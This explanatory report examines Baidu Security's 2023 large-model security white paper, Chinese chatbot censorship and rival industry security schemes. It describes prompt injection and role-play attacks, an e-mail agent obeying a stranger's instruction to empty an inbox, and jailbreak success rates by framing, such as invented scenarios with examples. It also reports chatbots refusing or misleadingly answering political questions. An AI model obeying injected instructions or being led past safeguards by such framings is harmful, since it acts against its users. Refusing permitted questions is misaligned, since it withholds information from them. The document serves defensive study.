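TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. It sets no test for these dangers, and none of them is among the ten risks Baidu lists.

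### The dispute over red-line answers

Baidu also sells its red-line answers as a knowledge base for other companies' models. The knowledge base covers questions about national leaders, the political system and the evaluation of policy. Baidu says it keeps answers objective, accurate, comprehensive and politically neutral, but also says that its own red-line answers uphold core socialist values. Answers written to support particular political values are not neutral in the usual sense.

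Baidu has a stronger argument in the law, since Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires those values and a provider that ignores them risks losing its service. The critics accept this, but Pan and Xu define censorship as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, so for them the legal duty is part of what makes these restrictions censorship.

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) go further in *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. They argue that China defines AI safety as political control rather than protection of users, and that the rules have created a market in which Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies. Baidu's offer to other model makers fits that description.

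Their account of the standard is one-sided, since 23 of its 31 risks fall outside the "core socialist values" group and many of those concern harms to ordinary people. The account is stronger on how testers apply the political categories. A companion set of test questions, from Fudan University and a state standards institute, classifies a question about planning a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

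Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the 2023 version of ERNIE Bot refused to answer 32% of the time, compared with 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 10% for ChatGLM, and between 0% and 2.8% for the American models.

The gap in errors was smaller. Between about 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the other models' responses. Some of these responses denied the question's premise, some left out essential facts, and some invented an answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. An error like this may be an ordinary hallucination, since it is hard to see how it would help a censor.

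Pan and Xu checked whether weaker technology or different training data could explain the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general ability was not the main cause. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed the refusal rates much less than switching to a model from another country. Pan and Xu caution, however, that they cannot prove regulation caused the difference.

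*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that found heavy blocking in a Baidu service. In March 2025, the researchers put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, five times each. The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once when asked in simplified Chinese.

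| Service | Questions blocked, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 61 |
| Kimi | 39 |
| DeepSeek | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 24 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 5 |

These figures count only blocking by filters around the model, so they are not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates. About 79% of Baidu-Chat's blocks came at the output stage, and the researchers recorded only one at the input. By contrast, two of the three live defences in the white paper act on the prompt. Output blocking was also inconsistent. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 affected questions triggered it in all five attempts.

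The restrictions extend to images. Ryan and colleagues asked models to describe photographs of protests, Chinese leaders and other sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship, followed by Baidu's ERNIE and Zhipu's GLM. ChatGPT moderated some descriptions, and Google's Gemini was the most open. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's information controls may influence American models too, though it found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

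Refusal rates probably understate the effect of red-line answers, because a prepared answer does not count as a refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers more than 100 prompts, found that DeepSeek refused most often, while ERNIE and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. In a NewsGuard audit reported in The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, five Chinese models, including ERNIE, repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time. The audit used only ten claims, all chosen from state-affiliated media, so the percentage is weak evidence about answers in general. Both tests are still evidence against Baidu's assurance of accuracy, which outsiders cannot check directly because Baidu has not published its red-line answers.

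## Reception and later work in China

The clearest trace of the 2023 white paper is in a report that the AI company SenseTime and a state research institute published four months later, which summarizes Baidu's scheme in its appendix. There is also reasonable evidence that the phone maker vivo works with Baidu Security and values its products. There is very little evidence of press interest. Several rivals published white papers on the same subject, but no evidence has been found that they borrowed from Baidu's.

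### Press coverage and citations

No news articles devoted to the white paper or academic works citing it have turned up. A vendor's product guide normally attracts little of either, so their absence is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Any influence the white paper had probably came through Baidu's customers and its work with other organisations.

### Customers

Baidu Security's best-documented customer is vivo. At its developer conference in Shenzhen on 10 October 2025, vivo named Baidu Security its best security technology partner for the third year running, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu’s Large‑Model Security Guard Won Vivo’s Top Security Partner Award* (2025). Vivo also presented a three-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone, as 环球网's *vivo宣布AI战略“个人化* (2025) reports.

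Baidu's technology management department runs Baidu Tech Salon, and no announcement from vivo about the award has turned up. Baidu probably did not invent a prize given at a public event, but its praise for the product is advertising. The article gives neither error rates nor the number of phones that carry the protection.

A model on a phone is hard to protect. An attacker who has the phone can try to reconstruct the model's parameters, and sensitive data may remain in the phone's memory. The phone has little computing power to spare for filters, and compressing a model to fit can make it easier to fool.

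Baidu reused much of the 2023 scheme, including the filters, the red-line answers and the automated judge. For phones, it added small filters that work offline, remote updates to the filtering rules, and a switch that turns the AI features off. The product also checks for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a prompt to override the model's rules, and for role-play requests made for the same purpose.

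Checking prompts on the phone could ease the conflict between privacy and content compliance, because the filter doesn't need to send them to a server. But the product can also upload logs, and Baidu Tech Salon does not say whether these include what users typed.

The award shows that vivo values Baidu Security as a supplier, but not that the white paper helped Baidu Security win vivo's business. Three awards in a row date the relationship back to 2023, so the companies may already have been working together when the white paper came out. Customers in general seem to buy large-model protection mainly to meet legal requirements. 数世咨询 (2025), a consultancy that surveyed Chinese vendors in this field, describes compliance as the main driver of a market that began to grow faster in 2025.

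### Joint industry documents

SenseTime and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) began work on *大模型可信赖研究报告* ("Research Report on Trustworthy Large Models") in September 2023, the month after Baidu's white paper, and published it in December. They list Baidu as a main contributor, along with Ant Group, Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud.

The last of the four company cases in the appendix is Baidu's "large model security solution". It repeats the white paper's four classes and its plan for regular blue-team tests of content. It takes up less than two pages, including two diagrams, and has no test results. SenseTime's own case does include some figures, such as accuracy above 99% in detecting faked images on common test sets.

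Baidu's influence on the main text is harder to judge. SenseTime and CAICT divide the risks differently, into those of the software framework used to build the model, the data, the model itself and the generated content. They discuss fake accounts and automated abuse under model risks, while Baidu puts them in a separate class.

Some details do match. Both documents use OpenAI's mass bans from April 2023 to illustrate account abuse, and both list the same five kinds of harmful content, from ethnic hatred to terror and violence, in almost the same order. Baidu may well have supplied these passages. But the bans were public knowledge, and a company that reviews content in China would probably use similar categories anyway.

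The evidence is weaker for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI 安全白皮书*. 黄 and colleagues name 15 contributing organisations, including Baidu, but do not say which chapters each one worked on. Only about three of the roughly 140 pages are specifically about the security of large models. The paper is divided between using AI for security and the security problems that AI creates, a structure that does not resemble Baidu's four classes.

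A listing shows that Baidu took part in some way, perhaps by sending text or commenting on a draft, but not that the other participants adopted its ideas. Both lists name Beijing Baidu Netcom, a Baidu company, rather than the security division, so only the case in the appendix indicates that Baidu Security was involved.

### Rival white papers

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT wrote the core chapters of *大模型安全研究报告* (2024) ("Foundation Model Safety Research Report"), and about thirty other organisations, again including Baidu, took part. 古 (2025) reports in *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* that the cybersecurity company 360 released its own *大模型安全白皮书* ("Large Model Security White Paper") at a conference on 8 November 2025. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, published *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025) ("Generative AI Security White Paper").

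| Publisher | Main division | Main addition to Baidu's 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud and CAICT (2024) | Training data, algorithm and model, system platform, business application | Developer tools, plug-ins and the software supply chain |
| 360 (2025) | Protection around the model, protection built into the platform | Company knowledge bases and platforms for agents |
| Volcano Engine (2025) | Regulatory compliance, data privacy, generative AI security | Models that work as agents inside business processes |

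Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent is a model that plans and carries out tasks with other software, and this changes what a security team has to protect. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT warn that flaws in popular developer tools such as LangChain may let an attacker run code or database commands. Plug-ins, which connect a model to other services, can leak data or pass on malicious instructions.

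An AI assistant that can read and delete a user's e-mail might obey a stranger's message telling it to empty the inbox. Baidu's 2023 output filter, which looks for high-risk words, would have nothing to remove because the harm is in the action. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend giving plug-ins only the permissions they need and asking the user to approve actions such as deleting e-mail. For supply-chain security, they advise developers to keep an up-to-date list of every outside component so that they can find and replace any with a known flaw.

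360 returned to the subject in 2026, when its AI security lab warned in a report on safety testing that the risks of models acting as "digital employees" now extended from wrong text to leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to 封面新闻's *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明”* (2026).

Like Baidu's white papers, the rival papers from Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend device checks, request limits and tests to tell people from bots. They also propose prepared answers, much like Baidu's red-line answers, for sensitive questions that a service can't easily avoid. These similarities are poor evidence of borrowing, since all these companies face the same regulator and already had similar anti-fraud tools.

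The SenseTime and CAICT appendix includes a case from Alibaba, which in 2023 had its own four areas: personal information, content, models and intellectual property. The first three closely resemble parts of Baidu's scheme, but such similarities can easily arise, since either company could have drawn these areas from the draft rules of April 2023.

### The complaint about fragmented schemes

No single scheme has gained general acceptance. CAICT had already helped write at least two frameworks when it published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") in January 2026, but it still wrote there that industry urgently needed an overall, systematic framework for action.

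*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, describes existing risk classifications as fragmented. Some researchers classify risks by their technical causes in the data, algorithm or model, while others start from the harm to people and society, and few connect the two. The article does not single out Baidu, but the white paper's four classes do not follow either approach consistently.

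贾 and colleagues sort risks by what triggers them. They used six language models and human experts to describe 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 on standard cards. In 255 cases the model failed on its own, and in 268 someone deliberately caused the problem. They then divided these two groups into nine categories and 28 types.

This helps classify the leaked identity number, which could fall under three of Baidu's headings. The leak is a privacy failure of the model if the chatbot reveals the number by accident, and information theft if someone extracts it on purpose. But a company often can't tell from a prompt what the user intended.

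They also grade risks, using five scores from 1 to 9:

$$\text{impact} = 0.6 \times \text{damage} + 0.4 \times \text{users affected}$$

$$\text{likelihood} = 0.4 \times \text{reproducibility} + 0.4 \times \text{exploitability} + 0.2 \times \text{discoverability}$$

Their example is a search engine's chatbot that gave dangerous advice about common medicines. Damage and users affected both score 9, so the impact is 9. The other scores, 7, 8 and 6, give a likelihood of 7.2, and the risk is rated high. The weights come from expert judgement, and the one for discoverability is questionable. An error that users can hardly notice scores low on discoverability, which lowers its likelihood, even though it may do harm for longer.

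A company could use grades like these to decide which protection to buy first. They would still not show whether the protection works.

### Baidu's later view of testing

No second edition of the 2023 white paper has been found, nor any other white paper on large models published under Baidu Security's own name from 2024 to 2026. The later paper with Intel came from Baidu's cloud division. The best evidence of how the security division's thinking changed is *LLM应用安全探索* ("Exploring the Security of LLM Applications"), a set of slides by 高, a member of the division's blue team. The slides are undated but refer to events of 2024.

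高 lists several weaknesses in testing. Testers relied heavily on fixed old questions, most of them about content compliance. They usually reached the model through a standard programming interface, while products with a graphical interface needed manual work. They took too long to add new kinds of attack. They also tested only the model and neglected the security of the system it was connected to.

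It is unclear whether 高 means Baidu's own tests or the whole industry's. The complaint about old questions is surprising if it concerns Baidu, because the white paper had proposed generating new questions from news and forums. Either Baidu had not put that plan into routine use, or 高 was mainly describing other companies.

The complaint about content applies more directly. In 2023 Baidu warned that the software around a model might execute malicious input, but its blue-team chapter was about finding unsafe answers. The slides put content compliance on the same page as OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications, which includes supply chains and models with too much power to act. OWASP is a non-profit that catalogues common software flaws. Baidu's blue team had therefore reached much the same conclusion as Alibaba Cloud and 360, though the slides don't show how far its routine tests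 had changed.

### Outside safety tests

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Baidu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the published count is not broken down by company.

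A crowd-sourced test in 2025 looked for vulnerabilities in Chinese AI products, including Baidu's ERNIE. Such a test can find flaws in a finished service, but it does not show which of Baidu's defences failed or which attacks they had stopped.

In July 2026 a Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics released a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models. The test used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology, asked both directly and in various disguised forms. 沈 (2026), in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, does not name the models, so it is unclear whether ERNIE was among them.

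| How the tester asked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Directly | 7.6% |
| With an emotional appeal and examples | 26.5% |
| With an emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| With an instruction on how the answer should begin | 43.4% |
| Within an invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Within an invented scenario, with examples | 53.8% |

Most models could refuse an open request, but 21 of the 38 refused less than half the time when testers combined a scenario with examples. The testers concluded that developers should build safety into a model's behaviour rather than rely only on keyword filters outside it. They also called for continuous red-team testing, because new attacks and model versions appear too quickly for a fixed test to stay accurate.

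This supports Baidu's decision in 2023 to combine word lists with classifiers and safety fine-tuning, but does not measure how well Baidu's combination works. Even a score for ERNIE would mix the effects of its training data, fine-tuning and filters, all of which Baidu may have changed since 2023. Testing the white paper's methods would require asking the same model the same questions with each defence switched on and off. Baidu could easily run this test, and perhaps a large customer could too, but neither has published one.
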